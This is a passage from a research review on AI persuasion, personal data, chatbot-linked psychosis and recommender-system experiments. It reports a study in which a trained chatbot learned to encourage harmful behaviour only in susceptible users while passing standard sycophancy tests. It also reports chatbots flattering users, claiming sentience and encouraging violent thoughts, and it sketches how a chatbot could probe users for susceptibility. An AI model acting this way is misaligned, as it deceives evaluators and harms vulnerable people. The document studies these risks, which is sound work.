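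The two tests probably differ mainly in how closely the information matched the questions. Park and colleagues' interviews and surveys covered politics, religion and family, as does the General Social Survey. Park and colleagues found that the interviews gave the answer to about one question in ten and some basis for inferring the answer to another four in ten. The 500 questions used to build the twins were largely about personality, mental ability and economic choices, which are less relevant to whether someone would share a particular news article. A persuader with years of chats may therefore be able to predict its user's views on subjects they have discussed, but not on others.

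### Predicting how lives turn out

Even data that social scientists collected with great care can be poor at predicting what happens to people. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, a 2017 contest to predict six outcomes when a child was 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. Researchers had followed thousands of American children since birth, interviewing parents, teachers and eventually the children, and visiting their homes. Contestants received 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, mostly from birth to age nine, and could train their models on the true outcomes for half the families.

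The organisers scored the predictions for other families with

*R² = 1 − (total squared error of the predictions ÷ total squared error from predicting the average for everyone)*

A perfect model scores 1, and one that does no better than predicting the average scores 0. The best of 160 teams scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. This reduced the typical error by about 11% for the first two and less than 3% for the rest. A simple model with four variables did almost as well. Three described the mother at the child's birth, and the fourth was the same outcome, or something close to it, at age nine.

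The contest is better evidence about long-term forecasting than about persuasion. A parent can lose a job because a factory closes, which no record of the family would reveal, whereas a persuader needs to predict only how someone will react in the next few minutes. The contestants also had no modern language models. But the result is evidence against the assumption that thousands of facts about a person must make an accurate forecast possible, and the organisers warn that predictability will vary between settings.

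### Average effects are easier to predict than individual ones

Language models can predict the average results of experiments surprisingly well. In the working paper *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate how samples of Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments. Its predictions correlated at 0.85 with the real effects. The final version, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, appeared in *Nature* in 2026 and covers 469 effects among 119,330 participants. GPT-4 was about as accurate as pooled human forecasts, and its accuracy remained high for studies it could not have seen in training. But it systematically overestimated the size of effects.

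Correlations were lower in another 15 "megastudies", which are closer to a persuader's problem because they typically test many ways of changing the same behaviour. A forecaster can get a high correlation across different experiments by knowing that facts about a little-known policy move people more than facts about a famous politician, but knowing this doesn't help a campaign choose between 50 letters about a road charge.

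Predicting averages requires little or no knowledge of individuals. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports a system that did not learn from interviews or individual records, yet correctly predicted the direction of differences between groups 84.3% of the time. A campaign could use such a system to find the best single message for everyone. This would make AI more persuasive, but it would not support the claim that AI becomes more persuasive by knowing individuals.

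A simulation can also predict people's answers well but be wrong about what would change them. Suppose average support for a policy is 60 without a message and 62 with it, and a simulation gives 61 in both cases. Each estimate is off by only one point, but the simulation shows no effect from the message. Li and Ji found errors of this kind when they used three language models to simulate 59,508 participants in an experiment with 11 messages and exercises about climate change. The language models predicted individual answers nearly as well as simple statistical models fitted to real data, but their errors about average effects were roughly twice as large (about 9 percentage points compared with 4.4).

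Across the 62 countries, the models' errors in predicting answers had a correlation of only 0.10 with their errors in predicting effects. Showing the models answers from similar people made their simulated answers more realistic but made eight of nine estimates of effects worse. The models also linked opinions to behaviour too closely. Belief in climate change had a correlation of 0.11 with taking action in the experiment among real participants, but between 0.39 and 0.75 among simulated ones, depending on the instructions. A persuader who trusted such a simulation would often wrongly expect a change of opinion to change behaviour. All three models were small and inexpensive and are now out of date, so newer ones may do better.

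*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) tested whether newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, could simulate how individuals change their views. The researchers asked 391 British people for their views on universal basic income, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs, showed them three Reddit comments on each subject, then asked again. They gave the models each participant's demographic and personality data, their first answer and the same comments.

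All six main models failed to predict which comments people would find most convincing, and a search for the best message depends on that prediction. Real people disagreed more about which comments were convincing than the simulated people did. The simulated people also changed their minds more often than real people, but by less when they did. The personal data did not consistently improve the predictions. Knowing the person's first answer did, but a persuader can get that by asking.

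These were thin profiles, and a model with years of chats might do better. Language models can also partly estimate how far a conversation has shifted someone's belief. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, recorded 1,035 people's conversations with GPT-4o about everyday questions, such as whether to start investing. In some, the chatbot had a hidden aim. Other models predicted how far each person's belief had shifted, and their predictions correlated with the actual shifts at about 0.3 to 0.5, enough to pick which of two people moved further 60% to 67% of the time. But a shift between two ratings includes any change that would have happened without the conversation, so it isn't an individual treatment effect.

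Simulations will probably keep improving. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri, Wu and colleagues) trained models on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments, which improved their predictions for studies outside the training data. Effects on individuals will remain a problem, however, because no dataset contains them. Developers can train a simulation on people's answers and check its average effects against experiments, but they can't check the effect it predicts for a particular person.

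### What happens when a search relies on a flawed simulation

The gain from choosing the message with the best score follows the formula given earlier for choosing between replies:

*gain = m × r × s*

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the messages' true effects on the person, *r* is the correlation between the simulated and true effects, and *m* grows with the number of messages. For 1,000 messages, *m* is about 3.24. If *s* is 2 points and *r* is 0.3, the chosen message will be about 1.9 points better than an average one. Improving the simulation helps a persuader much more than trying more messages. Trying 10,000 messages raises the advantage only to 2.3 points, while increasing *r* to 0.9 with the original 1,000 raises it to 5.8.

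The simulation will also greatly overstate the winning message's advantage, because a message can rank first partly through lucky error. If each simulated effect is the true effect plus random error, an *r* of 0.3 means that simulated effects have a standard deviation of about 6.7 points. The best of 1,000 messages will then appear about 22 points better than average, when its real advantage is 1.9 points.

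If a simulation's errors are random, searching it for the most persuasive message will only give disappointing results, but systematic errors could make the search counterproductive. If simulated people give in to flattery and real people don't, a longer search will find more extravagant flattery, which could work less well on real people than an ordinary message. Simulated people do seem easier to persuade. *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans* (2025) tested attempts to encourage environmentally friendly behaviour. On a measure of sustainable consumption, real people's average rose by about 0.02, while the averages for two kinds of simulated participants rose by 0.14 and 0.25. Searching for the most effective message, which this experiment didn't do, would probably have widened the gap. Similarly, in five experiments by Park and colleagues, the best-informed simulations overestimated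 effects by a median factor of 4.9.

Testing the most promising messages on real people would catch many of these errors. The reward model in the British experiments was trained on real conversations, and using it to choose replies made some models more persuasive. An assistant could also learn from its own user's reactions every day. It would learn slowly, because each attempt changes the user and it can't observe how the user would have reacted to a different message.

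### Whether an effective message exists

A perfect simulation of the loyal party official would show all 1,000 messages failing. Searching can find an effective message only if one exists, and the propaganda warning that Altman recalled relies on the assumption that one does. The warning is almost impossible to refute, because someone can always propose another message.

The size of *s* in the formula depends on what the AI can vary. A thousand wordings of the same argument for a road charge may have nearly identical effects, and then an AI would gain little by choosing between them, even with a perfect simulation of the person. The effects would differ much more if the AI could also invent evidence, offer something in return or spend six months becoming a friend. The small differences that Coppock and colleagues found between adverts are therefore good evidence about campaign adverts, but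 they show much less about the full range of things a personal agent could try.

### When people notice

A message that fits someone too well may make them wonder how the sender knew so much. If a stranger's leaflet mentioned a man's mother and her bus route, he might throw it away. A simulation that hadn't learned how people react to such messages would not predict this.

Teaching people about AI may make them more resistant to its persuasion. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants who had played the part of a language model in training had 42% lower odds of giving in to persuasive AI than a control group. If AI had persuaded 40% of the control group, it would have persuaded about 28% of the trained group. The evidence is fairly weak, with a *P* value of 0.045. In a scenario about hotels, the trained group unexpectedly rated the AI persuader as more persuasive than the control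 group did. They may have become better at recognising its skill without giving in to it.

Ordinary experience with language models doesn't seem to have the same benefit. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that neither familiarity with the models nor trust in them affected how far a model's political slant moved people. The quiz takers who saw through Claude's false advice did become warier of it. But someone who receives the best of 1,000 simulated messages sees only that one, and they may have no reason to suspect anything if it is true, relevant and polite.

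## Whether persuasion is spread evenly or concentrated in susceptible people

A message that moves opinion by 2 points on average may move everyone by 2 points, or it may move 4% of people by 50 points and the rest not at all. Researchers call this variation between people **heterogeneity**, and the value of personal data partly depends on it. Choosing whom to approach hardly matters if everyone moves by the same small amount, but if a few people account for the whole effect, finding them could help a persuader far more than improving the message.

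### What experiments can detect

An average effect of 2 points could mean that everyone moves 2 points, or that 4% of people move 50 points and the rest don't move. Researchers can't observe a message's effect on one person, so they look for indirect signs, usually by comparing groups. If the susceptible 4% were all under 30, young people would show a much larger average effect than older people. But if 4% of the young and 4% of the old are susceptible, both groups move by an average of 2 points, just as they would if everyone moved 2 points.

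A second method compares the spread of final ratings in the treatment and control groups. Shifting everyone by the same amount leaves the spread unchanged, while large jumps by a few people can widen it. Suppose the control group averages 50 with a standard deviation of 25. If the susceptible people jump from 50 to 100, the standard deviation rises to about 26.9, which an experiment with 1,000 people in each group could just detect. But if they jump from 25 to 75, they end up as far from 50 as they began, and the standard deviation stays at about 25.

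Counting large jumps works better when people give a rating both before and after the attempt to persuade them. If 1% of the control group moved up by 40 points or more, perhaps through carelessness, and 5% of the treatment group did, an experiment with 1,000 people in each group would clearly show the difference. But if only one person in 1,000 were susceptible, an experiment would need about 80,000 people in each group to have a 50% chance of detecting them. That is more people than took part in all the British experiments of 2025.

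Experiments also miss people who never take part or leave early. Someone who is becoming psychotic or talks to a chatbot all night may be unlikely to join a survey panel. In the advert experiments of 2016, an average of 42% of those who started the survey didn't finish it. Coppock and colleagues found no evidence that the adverts drove people away, and they weighted the remaining answers to match the population. But weighting can't correct for an unrecorded trait, such as impulsiveness, if it made people both more likely to leave and easier to persuade.

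### Parallel persuasion

The best evidence that persuasion is evenly spread comes from comparisons between groups. In *Persuasion in Parallel*, Coppock (2021) argues from many randomised experiments that people respond to the same information in the same direction and by about the same amount, whatever their party, age, race, sex or education. For example, an argument for immigration makes both Democrats and Republicans slightly more favourable to it, though they may start far apart.

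Coppock concedes that it is easy to disprove the strong form of the claim, that information has exactly the same effect on everyone. The weak form is that there is no backlash, meaning that information doesn't move one group towards a position and another away from it. None of his experiments found any backlash.

One of them tested a newspaper article by the Republican senator Rand Paul, who argued for replacing the American income tax with a single flat rate. People who had read it and people who hadn't rated a flat tax from 1 to 7. The table shows the article's effect on that scale:

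| Sample | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| 860 online workers | 1.13 | 0.54 |
| 518 policy professionals | 0.52 | 0.29 |

All four groups moved towards the senator's view. But among the online workers, Republicans moved about twice as far as Democrats, and judging by the standard errors, this difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Coppock considers the effects similar in practical terms. In Coppock, Mutz and colleagues (2023), *Conversation Among Critics*, the political scientist John Sides asked whether persuasion should still count as parallel if one party moves two or three times as far as the other. Jamie Druckman pointed out that the book doesn't examine how responses vary with people's ability and motivation to think about a message, or test messages aimed at particular people.

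If arguments don't cause backlash, meaning they never push people toward the opposing view, a persuader can safely send everyone the same one and has one less reason to want personal data. Some campaigns may still cause backlash, as Working America's leaflet in North Carolina seemed to.

Coppock also excludes group cues, his term for messages about which groups support a policy. Hearing that Republicans in Congress back a bill usually makes Republican voters like it more and Democratic voters like it less. Several of the critics thought that most real political messages contain such cues. A persuader who uses them needs to know the listener's party, and an assistant that knew its user's loyalties could mention only the endorsements that would help its case.

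Parallel persuasion is also compatible with a few people in each group accounting for most of the change. Coppock's evidence makes it unlikely that party or age identifies the people who are easiest to persuade, but it doesn't rule out that such people exist.

### How widely AI's effects are spread

Hackenburg and colleagues sorted participants in the 2026 contests between AI and expert persuaders in 14 ways, by demographic, political and psychological traits, which produced 49 overlapping groups. AI's lead over the human persuaders was statistically significant in 45 of them, where it ranged from 3.3 to 9.0 points.

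This tested AI's lead over human persuaders, and a consistent lead doesn't show that everyone is equally easy to persuade. Suppose AI moves young people by 20 points and human persuaders move them by 14, while AI moves older people by 8 and humans move them by 2. AI leads by 6 points in both groups, but it moves young people two and a half times as far as older people.

Only two of the 14 traits clearly affected the lead. It was 8.7 points for people at the 25th percentile of initial agreement with the position and 3.7 points for those at the 75th, perhaps partly because people who already agree have less room to move. It was also larger for people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points) than for those who knew more (5.4 points). A persuader could learn both traits by asking a question or two, without any record of the person's life.

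Other results from the same contests show that AI's effect wasn't confined to a handful of people. Its average effect was 13.9 points, so if nobody moved by more than 50 points, at least 28% of people must have moved. Under the same limit, an advert with an average effect of 1 point could get all of it from 2% of its audience, but a persuader with a large average effect must move more people.

The number of people who changed sides supports the same conclusion. Between 24% and 34% of opponents ended up supporting the position after talking with different groups of human persuaders, compared with the 48% who did after talking with AI. The overall difference was 16.5 percentage points. Because participants were assigned to persuaders at random, this implies that at least about one opponent in six would have been persuaded by AI but not by a human.

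AI's ordinary persuasive effect on policy opinions is therefore fairly widespread, at least among people who join online studies. The case that the effect is concentrated in susceptible people is stronger for rarer and more harmful kinds of influence, which an experiment on opinions about pensions or road charges wouldn't reveal.

### A model that learned whom to manipulate

A chatbot can learn to treat susceptible people differently without anyone intending it. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed this in simulations. The researchers started with Llama 3 8B, a small model that already had safety training. It talked with simulated users, and other AI models rated its replies as those users would. The researchers trained it to write more replies like the well-rated ones, then repeated the process with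 the newly trained model.

In one setting, users described problems such as a temptation to take drugs. Most users rewarded sensible advice, but 2% rewarded encouragement to do what they wanted. The model could see a short background for each user, which portrayed the 2% as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. It learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2% while still giving everyone else appropriate advice.

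A simplified version of the incentive explains why. Suppose every user gives a thumbs-up to the kind of reply they want and to no other:

| What the model does | Thumbs-up per 100 users |
|---|---|
| Gives everyone sensible advice | 98 |
| Encourages everyone | 2 |
| Encourages only the susceptible users | 100 |

Training favours whatever earns the highest score, so even two extra thumbs-up can teach the model to tell users apart. The effect showed little sign of weakening when Williams and colleagues made the susceptible group even smaller. It also persisted when they stopped describing the susceptible users as gullible, so the model could evidently use other clues.

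The manipulation was hard to detect because it was rare. A tester who posed as an ordinary user would have seen good advice, and the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored no worse than the original on standard tests for toxic language and **sycophancy** (telling people what they want to hear). Adding safety examples to the training didn't help much, even when they made up three-quarters of the data.

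The experiment also shows how personal information can make feedback more dangerous. A model usually has no personal information about a developer's paid raters, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. When users give the feedback, the conversation they rate also contains information about them.

But Williams and colleagues used simulated users of two distinct types, with backgrounds written to reflect the difference, whereas real people leave fainter and more contradictory clues. The models were also small and date from 2024, although the same harmful behaviours emerged in a larger model, Google's Gemma 2 27B, when all users were susceptible. A thumbs-up measures approval, so the model learned which users it could please by giving bad advice, not how to change anyone's mind about an issue somebody else had chosen.

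### Delusion and dependence among chatbot users

Real users have since reported harm like that in these simulations. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 391,562 messages from 19 people whose chatbot use had harmed them psychologically, according to the users or their families. Some believed that their chatbot was conscious or that they had made great discoveries in physics. The researchers labeled the messages with a language model and checked a sample by hand.

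More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and 21.2% misrepresented the chatbot as sentient. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in about a third of cases. Conversations tended to go on much longer after a message expressing romantic interest or friendship. Such messages may keep people talking, or people who talk for a long time may become attached.

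Moore and colleagues chose these logs because they showed delusions, and the study had no comparison group of ordinary users. The logs therefore can't show how common such cases are. They also can't show that sycophancy caused the delusions, since chatbots might flatter healthy users just as often.

Company figures give some idea of scale. According to Moore and colleagues, Anthropic classed 2.9% of conversations with Claude as "affective", which includes seeking advice, emotional support or companionship. That is an upper limit on the share in which people rely on Claude emotionally, and most of these conversations may be harmless. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of its users in a given week, or 70,000 of every 100 million, showed possible signs of an emergency related to psychosis or mania. The estimate counts everyone who shows such signs to ChatGPT, whatever the cause.

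Clinical records provide a separate estimate. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the notes of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care at an American medical centre. They found 28 with a psychotic disorder whose notes described chatbot use making their symptoms worse, or about one patient in 7,700. They compared these patients with two other groups who also had psychotic disorders:

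| | Chatbot use worsened symptoms | Ordinary chatbot use | AI featured in delusions, no recorded chatbot use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 28 | 17 | 28 |
| In their first psychotic episode | 17 | 3 | 8 |
| Earlier psychiatric hospital stay | 16 | 14 | 22 |
| History of psychiatric medication | 25 | 16 | 24 |

The researchers judged that the chatbot had amplified the patient's existing symptoms in 18 of the 28 cases. It seemed to have set off new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three.

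Bergson and colleagues' estimate measures something different from OpenAI's, although they say the two agree. The Bergson estimate covers more than three years and counts patients whose clinicians linked a chatbot to worsening symptoms, while OpenAI's covers a single week and includes people who would have been just as ill without ChatGPT. The hospital's count is probably too low because it leaves out patients whose clinicians never asked about chatbots and people who never sought care.

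### Cause and coincidence

Because hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, many will have a first psychotic episode during a period when they use one, even if chatbots have no effect on mental health. If one person in 5,000 had a first episode each year, 20,000 of every 100 million users would have one each year even without chatbots.

Chatbots may also appear in delusions simply because they are new. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* notes that people with psychosis have incorporated the technology of their day into their delusions for more than a century. Moore and colleagues mention a 1919 account of patients who believed that an "influencing machine" controlled them.

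The illness can also lead to the chatbot use. A person who becomes manic may stop sleeping and message a chatbot all night, which would link heavy use with psychosis even if the chatbot did nothing to cause it. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* cites surveys in which people who used chatbots more tended to have worse mental health, but either could cause the other.

Most researchers think that chatbots amplify delusions, rather than being their sole cause or merely coinciding with them. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his 30s whose mania it attributes to drugs, but whose chatbot appeared to confirm his delusions and contradict his doctors. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a user's existing vulnerability and pattern of use combine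 with a chatbot's sycophancy and factual errors. According to *Cercetătorii trag un semnal de alarmă*, a Romanian news report from Știrile ProTV, Morrin also reviewed 20 media reports and concluded that chatbots can reinforce delusions in vulnerable people, but that it is unclear whether they can produce psychosis in anyone else.

The timing of the hospital cases doesn't show that GPT-4o, a notably sycophantic model, made things worse. Clinicians recorded 24 of the 28 cases after OpenAI released it in May 2024, but more than half of the period the researchers searched came after that date, so about 16 cases would have fallen there even at a constant rate. Chatbot use was also growing, and press reports may have prompted clinicians to ask about it. Bergson and colleagues say their study can't establish cause, and *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, reaches the same conclusion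 about the evidence as a whole.

Deliberately giving vulnerable people a flattering chatbot would be unethical. But developers could still learn a lot when they release a less sycophantic version to some users before others, if they choose at random who gets it first. If signs of psychosis then became rarer in that group than among the other users, that would be good evidence that the older version had contributed to them.

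Even proof that chatbots amplify users' ideas would support only part of the forecasters' case, because in most of these accounts the chatbot agreed with an idea the user had raised.

### Finding people instead of tailoring words

If susceptibility is concentrated, personal data can increase a persuader's power without changing a word of the message. Suppose 4% of a million people would move by 50 points and nobody else would move at all. A prediction from their data flags 80% of the susceptible people and 20% of the others, which makes 32,000 susceptible people and 192,000 others:

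| | Average effect on everyone | Average effect on the people flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone moves by 2 points | 2 | 2 |
| 4% of people move by 50 points | 2 | 7.1 |

In the second case, where persuasion is concentrated in susceptible people, the persuader gets 80% of the total effect by approaching 22% of the people, even though six out of seven of them are not susceptible. In the first, where it is spread evenly, the same data are useless for choosing whom to approach. The British experiments would miss the benefit of making that choice, because they gave everyone the same kind of conversation and tested whether personal data improved the wording.

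The value of targeting susceptible people also depends on the consequences of failed attempts. Canvassers save a lot of time by skipping doors where they will fail. An AI can talk to everyone for very little money, so its operator saves less by being selective, unless reaching people is expensive. An operator who wants to avoid discovery has a stronger reason to be selective, because if an assistant tried to manipulate all its users, one of them would soon notice.

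All this assumes that a persuader can predict who is susceptible, and the evidence on that is mixed. Coppock's results suggest that age, sex and party are poor guides to who will respond to an argument. Experiments on similar voters, such as the ones Working America used to choose whom to visit, seem to predict this better. But they require measuring how people respond to the message, and a file of personal facts doesn't contain that information.

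In Bergson and colleagues' comparison, medical histories did little to identify the patients whom chatbots had harmed. Earlier hospital stays, medication and outpatient treatment did not differ significantly between the three groups, but the proportion of patients in a first episode did. With only 28 cases, the study could have missed real differences, and clinicians may simply ask more questions during a first episode. But if people are most vulnerable when they first become ill, a persuader would learn more from last week's messages than from thousands of older facts. A personal assistant would have those messages, but a data broker probably wouldn't.

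Vulnerable people are even harder to identify when they are rare. If 0.07% of users were vulnerable in this way, and a test caught 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else, only 6% of the people it flagged would be vulnerable. Those errors would be a serious problem for a company trying to offer help without alarming healthy users, but they might not matter to someone looking for people to exploit.

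A chatbot could also find out who is susceptible by trial and error. It might offer a little flattery or a dubious claim, see how the person reacts, and go further only with those who respond well. It would need no profile at the start but would build one as it went. Williams and colleagues tried training models over exchanges of up to ten steps, which might have let such a strategy develop. The training was unstable, and the models became no more harmful than those trained on one or two steps.

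## What recommender systems show about influence optimized on individuals

Social media companies already learn by trial and error what each person responds to, using **recommender systems**, the software that decides which posts or videos each user sees. Facebook, YouTube and X have spent years training theirs on records of individual behaviour, with far more data per person than the experiments on tailored messages used. If knowing people in detail gave great power over their opinions, these systems would be a sensible place to look for it. In comparing personal agents with TikTok, Amodei also assumes that a feed already has some power over its users, which an agent could exceed.

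### How engagement ranking works

Platforms commonly put the posts a user is most likely to react to at the top, a method called **engagement ranking**. It runs in a loop:

1. The platform logs what the user does, such as clicking, liking, replying or pausing on a post.
2. For each post it could show next, a model trained on these logs predicts how likely the user is to react in various ways. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, report that Twitter (now X) predicted ten kinds of reaction in April 2023, including reposting, replying and lingering on a post for at least two minutes. TikTok reportedly predicted how long someone would watch a video and whether they would like it or comment.
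3. The system multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results.
4. The posts with the highest scores go to the top of the feed.
5. The user reacts to the new feed, and those reactions go into the log.

With only two kinds of reaction, the score would be

*score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a reply × chance of a reply)*

Suppose a recommender system gives a like a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 10. A friend's holiday photo has a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. A post insulting the user's political party has a 4% chance of a like and a 5% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.04 + 0.5 = 0.54 and appears first. The system estimates these chances from the user's personal data, so someone who never replies to political posts would see the photo first.

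The score does not measure what the user believes afterwards, so an insult that provokes an angry reply scores well even if it changes nobody's mind.

### The 2020 election experiments on Facebook and Instagram

During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta changed the feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users and surveyed their political attitudes. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved a random group for three months from the ranked feed to a chronological one, which shows the newest posts first.

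The ranked feed held attention better. According to the Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), participants who kept it spent 73% more time per day on the platform than the average monthly user, while those with the chronological feed spent 37% more. (The participants were heavy users to begin with.) The chronological feed therefore cut their time by about a fifth, but it had no significant effect on their political knowledge, positions on issues or **affective polarization** (dislike of the opposing party).

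Two other experiments had similar results. One removed every reshared post from people's Facebook feeds. The other, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), studied 23,377 Facebook users and, for some of them, reduced the share of content from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups.

| Change to the feed | Effect on use | Effect on political attitudes |
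|---|---|---|
| Newest posts first | About 21% less time | None detected |
| No reshared posts | About 5% less time | None detected |
| Like-minded content cut from 54% to 36% | Fewer reactions to like-minded content in total | None detected |

Nyhan and colleagues found that three months of a substantially different feed had little effect. They could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on each of their eight measures. On a scale from 0 to 100 where ratings have a standard deviation of 25, that is 3 points. A single chatbot conversation in the British experiments of 2025 moved opinions by about three times as much. The comparison favors the chatbot, because it argued about policies instead of parties or candidates, and participants gave their ratings right after the conversation.

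Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, who led the academic team, said they didn't know why. They suggested that three months might be too short, that people had already used these platforms for years, or that people get information from many other places.

The experiments may also have missed some effects. The chronological feed changed several things at once, and some of those changes might have cancelled each other out. On Facebook, it cut uncivil content by 43% but increased content from untrustworthy sources by 69%. Tech Policy Press' *What Can We Learn from the First Studies* argues that this makes the chronological feed a poor alternative to the ranked one. Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, adds that people who lost the ranked feed spent more time on TikTok and YouTube, which also use recommender systems. Their friends kept ranked feeds, so the algorithm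 still influenced what those friends saw and shared.

Political content also made up only 6.9% of the median American user's Facebook feed. Someone who scrolled for half an hour a day would see about two minutes of it, spread across all political subjects, whereas a chatbot in the British experiments spent the whole conversation on a single subject.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

If a ranked feed's effects persist after it is turned off, an experiment that only turns it off may miss them. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) therefore tested both turning the feed on and turning it off. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to the ranked or the chronological feed and paid them to use it for about seven weeks. About three-quarters had been using the ranked feed beforehand, and the rest the chronological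 one. The effects below are in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | 0.14 (0.03 to 0.25) | −0.06 (−0.12 to 0.01) |
| Conservative views on policy and current events | 0.12 (0.04 to 0.21) | 0.02, not significant |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00, not significant | 0.00, not significant |

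People who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one became 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to view the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. Switching the algorithm off didn't move opinions back.

Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow explain much of this asymmetry. The ranked feed showed users posts by conservative activists they didn't follow, and some users began following them. After the experiment, posts from conservative accounts would have been 60% more common in these users' chronological feeds than in the feeds of people who had never switched. Turning the algorithm off would leave those posts in place. This might also be why the 2020 experiments found no effect, since most people in them had used ranked feeds for years.

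The finding needs some caution because only 1,206 participants began on the chronological feed. They had chosen that feed, so they may respond to a ranked one differently from other people. The shift also seemed to come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. The two sets of results conflict less than they appear to, because an effect of 0.12 standard deviations is at the limit of what Nyhan and colleagues could rule out.

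The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of personal data, which is the larger problem for the forecasters' argument. X's algorithm personalizes the feed, but it also favours posts that are popular with everyone. The average post in the ranked feed had 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological one. The algorithm showed posts from news organisations 58% less often and posts from political activists 27% more often. It also raised the conservative share of political content for both Democrats and everyone else. Showing everyone the same popular activists' posts might have changed opinions just as much.

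The effect on engagement may also depend on when researchers measure it. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulated a switch to the chronological feed. It treated users as followers of any leading account they had reposted in the previous month. The simulated switch increased engagement in about a third of the months studied.

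### Moving hostile posts up or down

Researchers can also change what a ranked feed favours without replacing it. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) did this with a browser extension that 1,256 American users of X installed for ten days before the 2024 election. A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as hostility to the other party, opposition to bipartisanship and support for undemocratic practices, and the extension treated posts with at least four of them as hostile. After three days without changes, it moved hostile posts down the feed for one group and added more of them for another. Each group had its own control group with an unaltered feed.

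| Change | Exposure to hostile posts | Warmth towards the other party (0 to 100) | Time spent and activity on X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile posts moved down | −91% | +2.1 (0.2 to 4.1) | No significant change |
| Hostile posts added | +23% | −2.5 (−4.8 to −0.2) | No significant change |

The researchers calculate that each shift equals about three years of change in how coldly Americans feel about the other party. People also reported about 5 points less anger while scrolling when they saw fewer hostile posts, and about 5 points more when they saw extra ones. Those differences in emotion were gone by the final survey. The experiment has since appeared in *Science*, and AAAS's *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X’s feed can alter political attitudes* calls it direct causal evidence of what post ranking can do.

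Both confidence intervals for warmth come close to zero, so the true effects could be tiny. Adding about 11 hostile posts a day also had as large an effect as moving 85 down, which is odd. But the results of the two experiments are consistent in direction and compatible with the 2020 studies. If ratings of warmth have a standard deviation of 20, a shift of 2 points is 0.1 standard deviations, too small for Nyhan and colleagues to have ruled out. Politics also made up about a third of what these X users saw, so there was more to change.

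The 2020 chronological feed reduced the time people spent on the platform but had no detectable effect on their attitudes. Piccardi and colleagues did change attitudes, and found no detectable change in time spent. A company can evidently be very good at holding people's attention without being good at changing their minds. The rule that moved hostile posts down worked the same way for everyone, so it changed feelings by selecting a kind of content and needed no information about the reader.

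### What the systems select

A system can also predict people's behaviour well without finding what they value. Milli and colleagues tested this on 806 Twitter users in February 2023. They collected the top ten posts in each person's ranked feed and the ten newest posts from accounts the person followed, then asked the person about all of them in random order.

The ranked posts expressed more anger than the newest ones, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. They also left readers feeling worse about those opponents. Twitter's own tests had found that ranking made people spend more time on the site, so the company's data were good enough to keep people scrolling. But people wanted to see the ranked posts only slightly more than the newest ones (0.06 standard deviations), and they wanted to see the ranked political posts less than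 the newest political posts (−0.18).

Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed of the posts each person said they wanted. Its posts were less angry and less partisan, mostly because it dropped posts from the other political side. An assistant trained on its users' stated preferences might similarly learn to agree with them, as Barnes expected.

Studies of YouTube's recommendations disagree. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes one that found a **filter bubble**, especially for right-leaning users, in which recommendations mostly match what the viewer already thinks. Ledwich and Zaitsev examined 800 political channels and found that YouTube favoured mainstream media and politically neutral videos over radical ones. Another study found that recommendations drifted from sad videos to happier ones. According to Milli and colleagues, later research found that people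 often reach extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, which suggests that many are looking for them.

This evidence is about what YouTube recommends or how viewers find videos. It can't show how much the recommendations change viewers' opinions. To measure that, researchers would have to randomly assign viewers to different recommendations and survey them afterwards.

### Changing people so that they are easier to satisfy

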